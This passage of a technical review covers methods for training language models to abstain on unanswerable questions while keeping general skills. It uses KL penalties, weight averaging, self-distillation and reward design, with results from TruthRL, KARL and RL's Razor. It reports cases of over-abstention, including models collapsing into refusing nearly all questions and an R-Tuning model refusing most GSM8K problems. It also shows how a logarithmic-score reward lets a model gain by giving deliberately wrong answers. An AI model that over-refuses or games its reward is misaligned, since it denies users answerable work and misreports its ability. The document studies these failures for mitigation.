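Setting $\alpha=0$ gives the starting model, and $\alpha=1$ gives the trained one. The developer can try many values of $\alpha$ without further training. For a LoRA model, averaging is the same as multiplying the adapter's scale $s$ by $\alpha$.

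Moving only part of the way from the starting weights to the trained weights can keep most of the improvement in abstention while avoiding most of the loss in general capabilities. Suppose the general loss is lowest at the starting weights, the abstention loss is lowest at the trained weights, and both have constant curvature along the line between them. An averaged model that lies a fraction $\alpha$ of the way to the trained weights then has $\alpha^2$ of the full increase in general loss and $1-(1-\alpha)^2$ of the full reduction in abstention loss. At the halfway point, these shares are one quarter and three quarters.

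The trade-off is worse when gradients conflict, because the damage from conflict shrinks only in proportion to $\alpha$. In the two-weight example, halving the weight change produced by ten steps of abstention training reduces the damage due to conflict from 0.2 to 0.1 and the damage due to curvature from 0.625 to 0.156, so 31% of the total damage remains.

In *Mitigating the Alignment Tax of RLHF*, Lin, Lin and colleagues (2023) trained OpenLLaMA-3B on human preferences for helpful and harmless replies. Its reading comprehension and translation declined as its reward rose. They compared weight averaging with early stopping, LoRA, penalties on changes to weights or outputs, and several other methods, each at different strengths.

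All of these methods reduced the damage, but also the reward. For a given reward, averaging preserved more general ability than almost any other method. It also beat replay of pretraining data on two of the three groups of tests, even with up to four times as much replay data as preference data. Lin and colleagues suggest their replay sample was too narrow, since it covered only about 0.01% of the pretraining text.

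They recommend $\alpha=0.2$, which gives the trained weights a fifth of the total in their formula. At this value, they found less forgetting and no loss of alignment, whereas the simple calculation predicts that only 36% of the gain would remain. This may be because preference scores level off well before training ends, or because the loss curves differently than the calculation assumes.

The effect of averaging varied by layer. When the researchers averaged only the first third of the layers, both the reward and the general scores improved. They attribute this to early layers representing basic features of language, which are useful for both purposes. They therefore developed a version with a separate $\alpha$ for each third of the model, chosen to maximize the reward while keeping the average $\alpha$ fixed.

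They applied this version to Zephyr-7B-β, a chat model trained with DPO. Its reading score rose from 37.5 to 38.9 and its translation score from 36.6 to 37.2. A judge model preferred its replies to GPT-4's in 9.3% of cases, up from 8.1%. These gains are small, and the study gives no error bars for them, but none of the measures got worse.

In *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off*, Hu, Minixhofer and Collier (2025) studied calibration, the match between a model's confidence and its accuracy, which is more closely related to honesty. They averaged the weights of pretrained models with those of their instruction-tuned versions. Instruction tuning had made the models severely overconfident. For Gemma 3 12B, it increased the average gap between confidence and accuracy on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, from 2 points to 53.

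Averaging reversed much of this. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, Llama 3.1 8B had a gap of 32 points after instruction tuning, while an average with 70% weight on the tuned model had a gap of 6.5. The averaged model answered 33.0% correctly, compared with 31.5% for the pretrained model and 29.1% for the tuned one. Hu and colleagues also found that toxicity increased as the weights moved towards the pretrained model, so averaging can remove wanted behaviour along with the damage. *EpiCaR* (2026) uses the same kind of average as a baseline for a method that trains models to recognize what they do not know.

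No one seems to have published a test of averaging an abstention-tuned model with its starting model. The results above may not carry over, because a model either abstains or answers. Suppose the log-odds of "I don't know" against an answer are −2 in the starting model and +2 after training, and that they change linearly with $\alpha$. At $\alpha=0.2$ they are −1.2, so a model that always gives its most likely response answers again. If training had raised them to +10, they would be +0.4 at the same $\alpha$, and the averaged model would still abstain.

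Averaging would therefore undo the least certain abstentions first. Some of these are unnecessary, so over-abstention should fall, but the model would also guess more often on questions it cannot answer. To test averaging fairly, researchers would choose $\alpha$ on a separate set of questions, then compare the averaged model's coding and mathematics performance with that of a model trained to the same abstention rate using a different ratio of training examples.

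## KL penalties to the starting model

A KL penalty limits how much a model's outputs change during fine-tuning, whereas adapters and weight averaging limit how its weights change. The penalty is a term in the training loss that grows as the model's output probabilities move away from those of a reference model, usually a frozen copy of the starting model. The weights can still change in any way that doesn't affect the output probabilities.

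### The two directions of KL divergence

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares two probability distributions over the same outcomes:

$$\mathrm{KL}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_y P(y)\ln\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P \,\|\, Q)$ is zero when the distributions $P$ and $Q$ agree and positive otherwise. It is measured in nats when computed with natural logarithms. Swapping $P$ and $Q$ changes the result, because the divergence weights outcomes by their probability under $P$.

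Forward KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)$, averages over the starting model's responses and is large when training has made some of them much less likely, so it roughly penalizes losing old behaviour. Reverse KL, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})$, averages over the trained model's responses and is large when the starting model would rarely have given them, so it roughly penalizes adding new behaviour. Some papers swap the two names.

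Suppose training raises the chance of abstention on an unanswerable question from 2% to 90%. If "abstain" and "answer" are the only two outcomes, the reverse KL is

$$0.9\ln\frac{0.9}{0.02}+0.1\ln\frac{0.1}{0.98}\approx 3.2\text{ nats}$$

The forward KL is about 2.2 nats. If the model always abstained, reverse KL would rise only to 3.9 nats, but forward KL would become infinite because it would never give the answers it used to give. Differences in wording within each outcome can only add to these figures.

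### Which prompts to penalize

With a penalty, the training loss becomes

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_a+\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{x\sim D}\left[\mathrm{KL}\left(\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\right)\right]$$

where $\mathcal{L}_a$ is the abstention loss, $\lambda$ is the coefficient and $D$ is the set of prompts on which the developer compares the two models.

If $D$ consists of the unanswerable training questions, the penalty opposes the change that the abstention loss is meant to produce. In the two-outcome example, the abstention rate that minimizes the combined loss is $(1+0.02\lambda)/(1+\lambda)$, which is 91% for $\lambda=0.1$ and 51% for $\lambda=1$.

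A penalty on coding requests doesn't inherently conflict with learning to abstain. A model could abstain on 90% of unanswerable questions and keep exactly its old probabilities on code, making the penalty zero. In practice, the model needs enough spare capacity to do both. *Forgetting in Language Models* describes a six-million-parameter model that had been pretrained for so long that it had little capacity left, and it could improve its Spanish only by getting worse at English. A model of the same kind with less pretraining improved its Spanish under the penalty without getting worse at English.

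Answerable factual questions are also useful penalty prompts because they guard against over-abstention. As with self-generated replay, this works only if the starting model answers them correctly. Some researchers compute the penalty on plain text instead of prompts. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) describes a penalty computed on 100 sentences from Wikipedia and books for each weight update.

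Reinforcement learning usually applies the penalty to the training prompts themselves. Chen, Razin and colleagues (2025), in *Retaining by Doing*, give the distribution that maximizes reward minus $\beta$ times the reverse KL:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Here $r$ is the reward and $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. If abstaining earns 1 and answering earns 0, the log-odds of abstention rise by $1/\beta$. Raising the abstention rate from 2% to 90% requires a $\beta$ of about 0.16. From the same starting rate, the optimal policy abstains 5.3% of the time with $\beta=1$ and almost always with $\beta=0.05$.

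### Training uncertainty estimates with a divergence term

Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know*, added a related penalty to honesty fine-tuning. They trained Llama 2 and Mistral models to estimate the chance that an answer is right:

1. The model answers about 20,000 questions sampled from 16 public datasets.
2. A program marks the multiple-choice answers, and GPT-3.5 Turbo marks the open-ended ones.
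3. A LoRA adapter learns to read a question with its proposed answer and to output one of two tokens, meaning "correct" or "incorrect". The probability of the first token serves as the confidence.

To keep the tuned model's predictions near the original ones, they penalized the Jensen–Shannon divergence on the target text:

$$\mathrm{JSD}(p\,\|\,q)=\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(p\,\|\,m)+\tfrac12\mathrm{KL}(q\,\|\,m),\qquad m=\tfrac12(p+q)$$

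The Jensen-Shannon divergence treats the fine-tuned and starting models symmetrically and never exceeds $\ln 2$, or 0.69 nats. The shift in abstention from 2% to 90% gives a divergence of 0.48 nats. Kapoor and colleagues chose this measure because it worked better than KL in either direction.

In results averaged over six models, the penalty lowered the average gap between confidence and accuracy from 29.9% to 10.8%. The chance that a right answer gets higher confidence than a wrong one barely changed, from 70.2% to 71.6%, so the penalty mostly corrected the level of the confidence scores. With the full method, the models also gave lower confidence on unanswerable questions, although the training had focused on questions with known answers. About 1,000 graded examples were almost as useful as 20,000.

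The experiment compares calibration with and without the penalty, so it does not show whether the penalty preserves mathematical or coding ability. The design also avoids much of the risk of losing those abilities, because one set of weights answers the questions and another judges the answers. Kapoor and colleagues would like a single model to do both, which would make the penalty's protection more important.

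### RL's Razor

The best evidence for staying close to the starting model comes from *RL's Razor* by Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025). They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct separately on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot-control model on picking up a can. For each task, they compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on the same prompts. The reinforcement learning used a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, with no KL penalty. The supervised targets for mathematics came from DeepSeek R1 and those for chemistry from GPT-4o.

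They trained dozens of language models with different learning rates and other settings, and compared the best trade-offs each method could reach. They measured forgetting as a drop in scores on six benchmarks, including MMLU, IFEval and HumanEval. For the robot, they measured it as a drop in performance on opening and closing drawers.

At similar accuracy on the new task, reinforcement learning barely changed scores on the old tasks, while supervised fine-tuning lowered them. The difference was largest in mathematics, where even small gains from supervised fine-tuning came with large losses on the old tasks. On the chemistry task, the trade-off from supervised fine-tuning looked the same in models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters.

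The researchers needed hundreds of runs to find out what predicts forgetting, so they used a small image network. They first trained it to classify pictures of clothing and to label handwritten digits. Any label of the right parity counted as correct, so a 4 could be labelled 0, 2, 4, 6 or 8. They then trained the network further on only the digits and measured forgetting as the loss of accuracy on clothing. Because many labellings are equally correct, supervised training can pull the network towards one that is far from the labelling it already produces.

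The researchers fitted a curve predicting forgetting from each of several measures of change. The table gives $R^2$, the share of the variation in forgetting that each curve explains.

| Measure of change | $R^2$ |
|---|---|
| Forward KL on the new task | 0.96 |
| Reverse KL on the new task | 0.93 |
| Total variation, another distance between outputs | 0.80 |
| Size of the weight change, three measures | 0.34–0.58 |
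| Change in internal activity, two measures | 0.52–0.55 |

Forward KL predicted forgetting without using any clothing pictures. The relationship was weaker in the language models but still strong, with an $R^2$ of 0.71. Shenfeld and colleagues attribute the difference to noisy estimates of KL and accuracy.

Another experiment changed KL directly to test whether smaller KL causes less forgetting, which a correlation alone would not show. The researchers calculated the correct digit labels that were closest to the network's original outputs and used them for supervised training. The network then forgot even less than with reinforcement learning. Forgetting depended on how far the final outputs moved, and reinforcement learning did well because it trains on responses the model already tends to give. The study does not explain why a large shift on one task damages performance on another.

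Under the same theory, of all the models that always abstain on a question, the one closest to the starting model in reverse KL keeps the starting model's own abstaining responses in their original proportions. If those responses had a total probability of 2%, the reverse KL is $-\ln 0.02$, or 3.9 nats. If the model is instead trained to always give one fixed phrase that accounted for a tenth of that probability, the reverse KL is $-\ln 0.002$, or 6.2 nats. If the link between KL and forgetting holds for abstention, this is a further reason to have the model reword its refusals.

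### Later evidence on KL and forgetting

Work from 2026 partly supports the link between KL from the starting model and forgetting. *GFT* (2026) tracked Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B during training and found that supervised fine-tuning produced the largest KL and the most forgetting. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that scores several responses to a prompt against one another, kept the model much closer to its starting point. *Robust Policy Optimization to Prevent Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) covers 48 ways of fine-tuning a Mistral model. Most ended with a KL between 0.02 and 0.3 nats per token from the starting model, and the model's helpfulness collapsed beyond 0.3.

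That threshold may not carry over to abstention data. An intended shift that adds 3.2 nats of KL divergence over an eight-token refusal averages 0.4 nats per token, even if nothing has gone wrong.

*Evolutionary Strategies lead to Catastrophic Forgetting in LLMs* (2026) gives a counterexample. With evolution strategies, which try random changes to the weights and move towards those that score well, KL rose as performance on old tasks fell. With GRPO, performance on old tasks stayed stable over a broad range of KL and showed no association with it. The same KL can therefore accompany serious forgetting under one method and none under another.

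### Training with and without a penalty

An explicit KL penalty may add little to a method that already stays close to the starting model, even if low KL goes with low forgetting. Chen, Razin and colleagues trained four Llama and Qwen models with GRPO, once with a KL coefficient of 0.05 and once with no penalty. The balance between learning and forgetting was similar except when the Llama models were trained on instruction following. The researchers conclude that training on the model's current responses matters more than the penalty.

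Supervised fine-tuning has no comparable tendency to keep a model close to its starting point, so a KL penalty matters more there. *Updating Parametric Knowledge with Context Distillation Retains Post-Training Capabilities* (2026) tests one with a coefficient of 0.1. The researchers taught four chat models new facts from 5,000 invented news articles and then tested unrelated skills. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

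| Model | Training | New facts | IFEval | Hard mathematics | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | None | 15.5 | 80.7 | 49.9 | 78.7 |
| | No penalty | 40.9 | 65.8 | 24.5 | 69.5 |
| | KL penalty | 40.1 | 69.8 | 27.6 | 75.0 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | None | 26.4 | 72.7 | 37.2 | 71.1 |
| | No penalty | 44.6 | 64.4 | 23.9 | 56.1 |
| | KL penalty | 37.4 | 70.0 | 36.2 | 69.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | None | 20.1 | 85.3 | 20.9 | 70.1 |
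| | No penalty | 35.1 | 68.1 | 14.7 | 61.6 |
| | KL penalty | 33.7 | 64.9 | 16.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3-8B | None | 16.3 | 85.5 | 79.7 | 84.2 |
| | No penalty | 35.4 | 75.5 | 71.9 | 74.4 |
| | KL penalty | 30.8 | 77.8 | 70.3 | 79.9 |

The penalty preserved almost all of the smallest model's other skills, though the model also learned fewer of the new facts. It barely helped Llama. When the same models were trained on biomedical documents instead, Llama's instruction-following score was lower with the penalty (80.7%) than without it (85.3%).

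Lowering the learning rate, without any penalty, left Qwen2.5-7B at 76.7% on IFEval, 45.2% in mathematics and 81.7% on HumanEval, all well above the penalized model. However, it learned fewer new facts, 36.3% against 40.1%. All the runs in the table used the learning rate that taught the most facts, so they show the penalty under the hardest conditions. Still, a developer who wants to protect general capabilities should try a lower learning rate before concluding that a penalty is what preserved them.

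No abstention study seems to have trained the same model with and without a KL penalty and then tested both versions on mathematics or code. Kapoor and colleagues used the closest design, but they measured calibration. SEAT, described in the previous section, includes a KL term that its developers found necessary, but they judged it by whether models still admitted ignorance after learning new facts. The case for a KL penalty in abstention training therefore rests on evidence from other kinds of fine-tuning.

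### Compared with replay

A KL penalty pulls the model's whole next-token distribution toward the starting model's, while replay on fixed answers raises the probability of particular texts. Suppose the starting model gives 60% to naming a function "sort" and 30% to "order", and the replay text happens to use "sort". Replay pushes "sort" above 60%, while the penalty has no effect unless the probabilities have moved, in which case it pushes them back toward their starting values.

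The difference between replay and a KL penalty matters most when the text doesn't come from the model's own training data. In an experiment in *Forgetting in Language Models*, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct learned to write Verilog, a language for describing hardware. Because Llama's pretraining data is private, the researchers used data from Olmo 3 instead. Ordinary replay of this text made the model forget more on general-knowledge and science questions than no replay, probably because it also taught the model to imitate an unfamiliar source. A KL penalty on the same text almost eliminated the forgetting.

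The earlier calculation implies that the two methods have the same average gradient when the replay data is self-generated. The KL version is less noisy because it uses every possible next token, not just the sampled one.

### The reference term in direct preference optimization

Direct preference optimization has a reference model built into its loss. Rearranging the formula for $\pi^*$ expresses the difference in reward between two responses through their probabilities alone, because $Z$ cancels. DPO trains the model to make this difference large for each preferred response $y_w$ and rejected response $y_l$:

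$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}=-\ln\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\beta\ln\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1.

DPO's loss uses the reference model only to compare these two responses. If "I don't know" and "New York" both become ten times less likely, the loss stays the same, and the lost probability can go to any other text. This may be why DPO alone sometimes left Cheng and colleagues' model unable to produce the standard refusal. The loss also doesn't measure coding unless the preference data includes it.

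*RL's Razor* tests SimPO, which is similar to DPO but has no reference model. On the chemistry task, SimPO caused about as much forgetting as supervised fine-tuning. The study did not test DPO, so it does not show how much the reference term would have reduced forgetting.

### On-policy distillation

In distillation, a student model learns to match a teacher's output probabilities. On-policy distillation does this on text that the student writes itself:

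1. The student responds to a prompt.
2. The teacher reads the response and gives its own probabilities for every token.
3. Training moves the student's probabilities towards the teacher's.

Distillation with the unmodified starting model as the teacher is a KL penalty with no other objective. It can repair drift, but the student learns nothing new unless the teacher has extra information. *Rethinking On-Policy Self-Distillation for Thinking Models* (2026) describes versions in which the same model is both teacher and student, but only the teacher receives a correct answer, a demonstration or an error message.

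In *Self-Distillation Enables Continual Learning*, Shenfeld, Damani and colleagues (2026) used self-distillation from demonstrations. Their models learned new skills and facts better than models trained with supervised fine-tuning, and forgot substantially less. *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) reports a better balance between learning and forgetting than GRPO when a model learned programming from feedback. A model trained with supervised learning on the teacher's written responses learned less and forgot more, so having an informed teacher does not fully explain the benefit.

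For abstention, the teacher could be the starting model with a note in its prompt saying that it does not know where Willenborg was born. The student would learn to decline the question without seeing the note. On coding requests, the teacher would get no note, so the same loss would preserve the old behaviour. This would remove the conflict between target and penalty, since both come from one teacher. The studies above taught skills and facts, so it is unknown whether this method works for abstention.

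Generating responses during training is slow. The context distillation study avoids this by training the student to match the teacher's predictions on existing documents, with the teacher given context that the student lacks. Trained this way, Qwen2.5-7B learned more of the news facts (44.2%) than with ordinary fine-tuning, and its mathematics score fell only to 44.3%.

### Preserving the starting model's errors

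A KL penalty also protects mistakes. *Toward Plasticity-Preserving KL Regularization for Capability Retention in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows this by splitting forward KL into three parts. Let $Z$ be the chance of a correct response, and let $\pi^+$ and $\pi^-$ be a model's distributions over its correct and incorrect responses:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi_\theta)=\mathrm{KL}(Z_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,Z_\theta)+Z_{\text{ref}}\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^+_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^+_\theta)+(1-Z_{\text{ref}})\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi^-_{\text{ref}}\,\|\,\pi^-_\theta)$$

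The first term compares the chances of being right or wrong, so it keeps accuracy near the starting model's. The last term preserves the starting model's particular errors. Suppose the starting model is right 60% of the time and a correct response earns a reward of 1. With a penalty coefficient of 1, the accuracy that maximises reward minus penalty is 77% under forward KL and 80% under reverse KL. Without the penalty, it would be 100%.

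The proposed remedy, CoKL, keeps only the middle comparison, between the two models' correct responses. The researchers tested it on three Qwen3 models trained first on mathematics and then on general chat. In the table, a mathematics score of 100 means no loss during chat training, and 0 means as much loss as with no penalty. A chat score of 100 means the model learned as much as with no penalty.

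| Model | Skill | Reverse KL | Forward KL | CoKL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6B | Mathematics | 68.4 | 70.9 | 72.4 |
| | Chat | 85.2 | 92.6 | 100.5 |
| 1.7B | Mathematics | 26.4 | 72.9 | 75.1 |
| | Chat | 101.8 | 98.1 | 101.5 |
| 4B | Mathematics | −340.1 | 45.3 | 45.8 |
| | Chat | 78.3 | 101.7 | 104.0 |

The direction of the penalty mattered much more than whether it was restricted to correct responses. Forward KL preserved mathematics performance better than reverse KL at every model size, and the largest model lost more with reverse KL than with no penalty. CoKL's gains over forward KL were mainly in chat.

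CoKL needs a way to check answers, which is easy for mathematics and hard for open-ended writing.

### When the penalty cannot stop over-abstention

The usual penalty in reinforcement learning is reverse KL, and Che, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient*, show that it can fail when a model starts to refuse everything. Let $p$ be the chance that the model answers, $v$ the log-odds of answering, and $p_0$ and $v_0$ their starting values. The slopes of the two penalties with respect to $v$ are

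$$\text{reverse: } p(1-p)(v-v_0)\qquad\qquad\text{forward: } p-p_0$$

For a model that originally answered 98% of the time, the pull back towards answering has these sizes, before multiplying by the coefficient:

| Current chance of answering | Reverse KL | Forward KL |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.97 | 0.48 |
| 1% | 0.084 | 0.97 |
| 0.01% | 0.0013 | 0.98 |

As the model stops answering, the reverse KL penalty pulls it back toward the starting model more weakly. The reward's gradient shrinks by the same factor, so the model can get stuck abstaining.

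Che and colleagues observed this in Qwen2.5-1.5B, trained with a reward that penalized wrong answers. Its median chance of answering across 500 questions fell from 100% to below 1% within ten steps in all three runs. When forced to answer, the model was still right 94% to 97% of the time, so it was abstaining too much and had not lost knowledge. In a single run with a 7-billion-parameter model, the chance of answering also collapsed, then recovered after more than 6,000 steps.

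The researchers built the training mixture so that answering everything would lose reward on average, and they forced the model to choose between answering and refusing with its first token, so collapse may be rarer under ordinary conditions. Their control removed the reward signal from the hard questions but kept the penalty, so the experiment shows that the penalty was insufficient but doesn't measure how much it helped. In their theory, forward KL would keep the probability of answering from falling almost to zero.

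### Choosing the coefficient and paying for it

Coefficients from different studies are hard to compare because one program may sum KL over all tokens while another averages it, and the scales of the reward and the main loss also differ. In the CoKL experiments, a coefficient of 10 limited chat learning, 0.1 allowed mathematics performance to decline, and 1 was a reasonable compromise. *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) describes a run in which a coefficient of only 0.001 pulled a seven-billion-parameter model back towards its reference and stalled its progress on competition mathematics. *Group Pattern Selection Optimization* (2026) reports that removing the penalty raised average reasoning scores by 2.4 and 1.9 points in two models.

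A developer therefore has to try several values and measure abstention, over-abstention and general capabilities for each. The KL on held-out coding prompts takes little compute to measure and is a useful early warning, but it cannot replace the benchmarks, given the counterexample with GRPO.

The penalty requires the reference model's probabilities for every penalized token. Keeping a second copy of an eight-billion-parameter model in memory to compute them takes about 16 gigabytes at two bytes per weight. With LoRA, the developer can switch off the adapter to recover the starting model instead of keeping a second copy. Storing the probabilities in advance saves computation, but with a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens and two bytes per probability, a million tokens of text would fill 256 gigabytes.

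The penalty adds a moderate amount of computation. A training step takes roughly three times as much computation as running the model on the same text, and the reference model adds one more run. Most experiments in *Forgetting in Language Models* used a penalty batch a quarter the size of the main one, which by this estimate adds about a third to the computation for each step. Very small batches give a noisy estimate of the penalty. In the CoKL experiments, going from 8 to 16 penalty prompts per step preserved substantially more mathematical ability, while going from 16 to 32 added little.

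## Reward design and training on the model's own responses

In reinforcement learning, the reward determines how the model's behavior changes, including how often it abstains, while a KL penalty can only keep the model close to its starting point.

### When abstaining earns more than answering

Suppose a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer costs $c$. If the model has a chance $p$ of being right, answering earns on average

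$$p-c(1-p)$$

This is above zero, and answering therefore beats abstaining, when

$$p>\frac{c}{1+c}$$

The threshold is 50% at $c=1$ and 75% at $c=3$. At $c=0$, the expected reward for answering is $p$, which is never negative, so guessing is never worse than abstaining. This is the case in ordinary reasoning training, which gives a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for anything else. A model with a 2% chance of guessing Willenborg's birthplace correctly gets an average reward of 0.02 by guessing and 0 by admitting ignorance.

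Only the relative spacing of the rewards affects when abstaining is the better choice. If a correct answer earns 1, abstaining earns $a$ and a wrong answer earns $w$, answering has the higher expected reward when the probability of being correct is above $(a-w)/(1-w)$. This threshold is 0.5 whether the rewards for a correct answer, abstaining and a wrong answer are 1, 0 and −1 or 1, 0.5 and 0.

The threshold also applies to coding and mathematics problems in the training data. With $c=3$, the best policy declines a programming task that the model would solve 60% of the time, although a user who can run tests might prefer an attempt. A developer can avoid this over-abstention by setting $c=0$ for these tasks and penalizing wrong answers only on factual questions.

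A model can follow the threshold only if it can estimate its chance of answering each question correctly. If it can't tell which questions it is more likely to get right, $p$ is its average accuracy for every question, and at $c=1$ a model that is right 40% of the time gets the most reward by refusing them all. The collapse that Che and colleagues produced began in a similar way.

### TruthRL

In *TruthRL*, Wei, Yang and colleagues (2025) trained models using GRPO, with rewards of 1, 0 and −1 and a very small KL coefficient of 0.001. They trained on CRAG, a set of factual questions that each come with up to 50 web pages. They tested the models on CRAG, Natural Questions, and two sets of questions that take several steps to answer, HotpotQA and MuSiQue.

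GRPO subtracts the group's average reward from each response's reward. Abstaining scores 0, so training makes abstaining more likely when a group has more wrong answers than right ones, and less likely when it has fewer. With a binary reward, where anything except a correct answer scores −1, abstaining scores the same as a wrong answer, and the models soon stopped abstaining.

The baselines included supervised fine-tuning on true answers and a version of R-Tuning that assigned "I don't know" to any question the model missed in all 256 attempts. Another baseline, rejection sampling, used the same rule but trained on reasoning the model had written itself. Two others used reinforcement learning, one from human feedback and one from feedback about what the model knows. The table gives results for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct as percentages averaged over the four datasets.

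| Method | Right, with documents | Wrong | Abstained | Right, no documents | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 37.7 | 54.1 | 8.2 | 32.1 | 53.1 | 14.8 |
| Supervised, true answers | 41.1 | 58.9 | 0 | 24.8 | 75.2 | 0 |
| R-Tuning version | 40.1 | 48.8 | 11.1 | 19.9 | 33.5 | 46.6 |
| Rejection sampling | 37.7 | 53.5 | 8.8 | 31.7 | 56.8 | 11.5 |
| Human feedback | 42.9 | 49.6 | 7.5 | 20.7 | 57.8 | 21.5 |
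| Knowledge feedback | 37.0 | 35.4 | 27.6 | 24.9 | 34.7 | 40.4 |
| Two-valued reward | 52.2 | 47.7 | 0.1 | 36.7 | 63.3 | 0 |
| TruthRL | 44.4 | 18.8 | 36.8 | 31.0 | 20.5 | 48.5 |

TruthRL cut wrong answers by more than half, both with and without documents. With documents, its share of right answers was 6.7 points higher than the starting model's but 7.8 points lower than that of the same method with a two-valued reward, which is the better control. For Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the share of right answers fell even relative to the starting model, from 38.6% to 37.6% with documents and from 22.7% to 18.6% without.

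Wei, Yang and colleagues also varied the reward for abstaining. On CRAG, with documents, the results moved in the direction that the threshold predicts:

| Reward for abstaining | Threshold | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7 | 26.9 | 15.4 |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6 | 19.4 | 24.0 |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5 | 15.8 | 33.7 |

They conclude that 0 is the best reward for abstaining, but their main score, the share of right answers minus the share of wrong ones, equals the average reward when abstaining earns 0. If an abstention counted as half a right answer, the model in the bottom row would score 51.6 and the one in the middle row 49.2. The best reward therefore depends on how much an abstention is worth to the user. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) likewise treats the abstention reward as a direct control over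 the balance between accuracy and hallucination.

The only unrelated ability in the TruthRL tests was school mathematics. The models had trained on factual questions, then attempted GSM8K:

| Method | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 83.0 | 16.3 | 0.7 |
| Supervised, true answers | 16.3 | 83.7 | 0 |
| R-Tuning version | 2.4 | 6.4 | 91.3 |
| Rejection sampling | 79.5 | 19.6 | 0.9 |
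| TruthRL | 84.6 | 12.7 | 2.7 |

The R-Tuning model refused to answer nine-tenths of the questions on a mathematics test that the starting model mostly got right. Besides over-abstaining, it may also have lost ability, since it got only about a quarter of its attempts right. The model trained on true answers never refused but also did badly, probably because its training targets were answers without reasoning, so it stopped working through problems before answering. The model trained with rejection sampling, whose targets included the model's own reasoning, lost only 3.5 points.

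TruthRL's gain of 1.6 points is about one standard error in an unpaired comparison, so the safest conclusion is that mathematics performance stayed level. The table omits the binary reward, so it doesn't show whether rewarding abstention lowered scores compared with ordinary reinforcement learning. TruthRL does not test coding or instruction following.

### How an abstention reward can go wrong

*KARL* reports that the same fixed rewards of 1, 0 and −1 led to so much abstention early in training that the model never recovered. GRPO's scaling helps explain this, because it divides rewards by the standard deviation of the group. In a group of four abstentions and four wrong answers, each abstention gets an advantage of +1 and each wrong answer −1, whether abstaining earns 0 or −0.9. If a model starts out failing most questions, nearly every group pushes it towards abstaining, and lowering the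 reward for abstention barely weakens the push. *KARL* therefore lets the model explore what it can answer first and calibrates abstention in a later stage. Che and colleagues say their theory predicts this "abstention trap", among other problems.

*To Answer or to Abstain* instead sets a separate refusal reward for each question. A version of the search agent trained without abstention first estimates its chance $\hat p$ of answering correctly, and refusing earns about $1-\hat p$. If the estimate is accurate, refusing earns more on average than answering when the chance of a correct answer is below 50%. This is the same threshold as with a fixed reward of 0.5, but the difference in expected reward between the two choices is twice as large. To discourage early refusals on hard questions, the method keeps the estimate at or above a floor such as 5% and adds a penalty that depends on the refusal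 rate in each batch.

Faulty marking can also make a model abstain on almost everything. When Wei, Yang and colleagues replaced their usual language-model judge with a simple rule-based checker, the model trained with TruthRL answered no CRAG questions correctly, answered 3.6% incorrectly, and abstained on the rest. A checker that rejects correct answers because of their wording lowers the model's apparent chance of success. If the reward favors answering only when that chance is above 50%, and the checker rejects 40% of correct answers, the model must actually be right more than 83% of the time for answering to earn more reward than abstaining. A developer who sees a sudden rise in abstentions should therefore check the marking before concluding that the model has lost knowledge.

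Abstention rewards may also limit what a model learns later. Reinforcement learning improves a skill by rewarding successful attempts, and a model that declines hard problems makes no attempts at them. Comparing accuracy before and after training wouldn't reveal this limit, because the model didn't have the missing skills before training either.

### Rewarding stated confidence

A model can express doubt without withholding its answer. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, had models write an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong with it and a confidence $q$ between 0 and 1. With $z=1$ for a correct answer and $z=0$ for a wrong one, the reward was

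$$R=z-(q-z)^2$$

The subtracted part is the Brier score, a standard penalty for inaccurate probabilities. A confident error earns −1, while a wrong answer with zero confidence earns 0. It might seem that a model could avoid the penalty by giving answers it knows to be wrong, but the expected reward rules this out:

$$\mathbb{E}[R]=p-p(1-q)^2-(1-p)q^2$$

This is largest when $q=p$, where it equals $p^2$. The model therefore does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

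The logarithmic score, another penalty for inaccurate probabilities, lacks this property. It gives a deliberately wrong answer with zero confidence more reward than an honest attempt with less than about a 65% chance of success. Damani and colleagues tested this on a guessing game with five options. The model trained with the logarithmic score gave an invalid answer almost every time and scored 0%, while the Brier version scored 34.4%. The difference was smaller on HotpotQA, where the logarithmic version's accuracy was 59.5% and the Brier version's was 62.1%.

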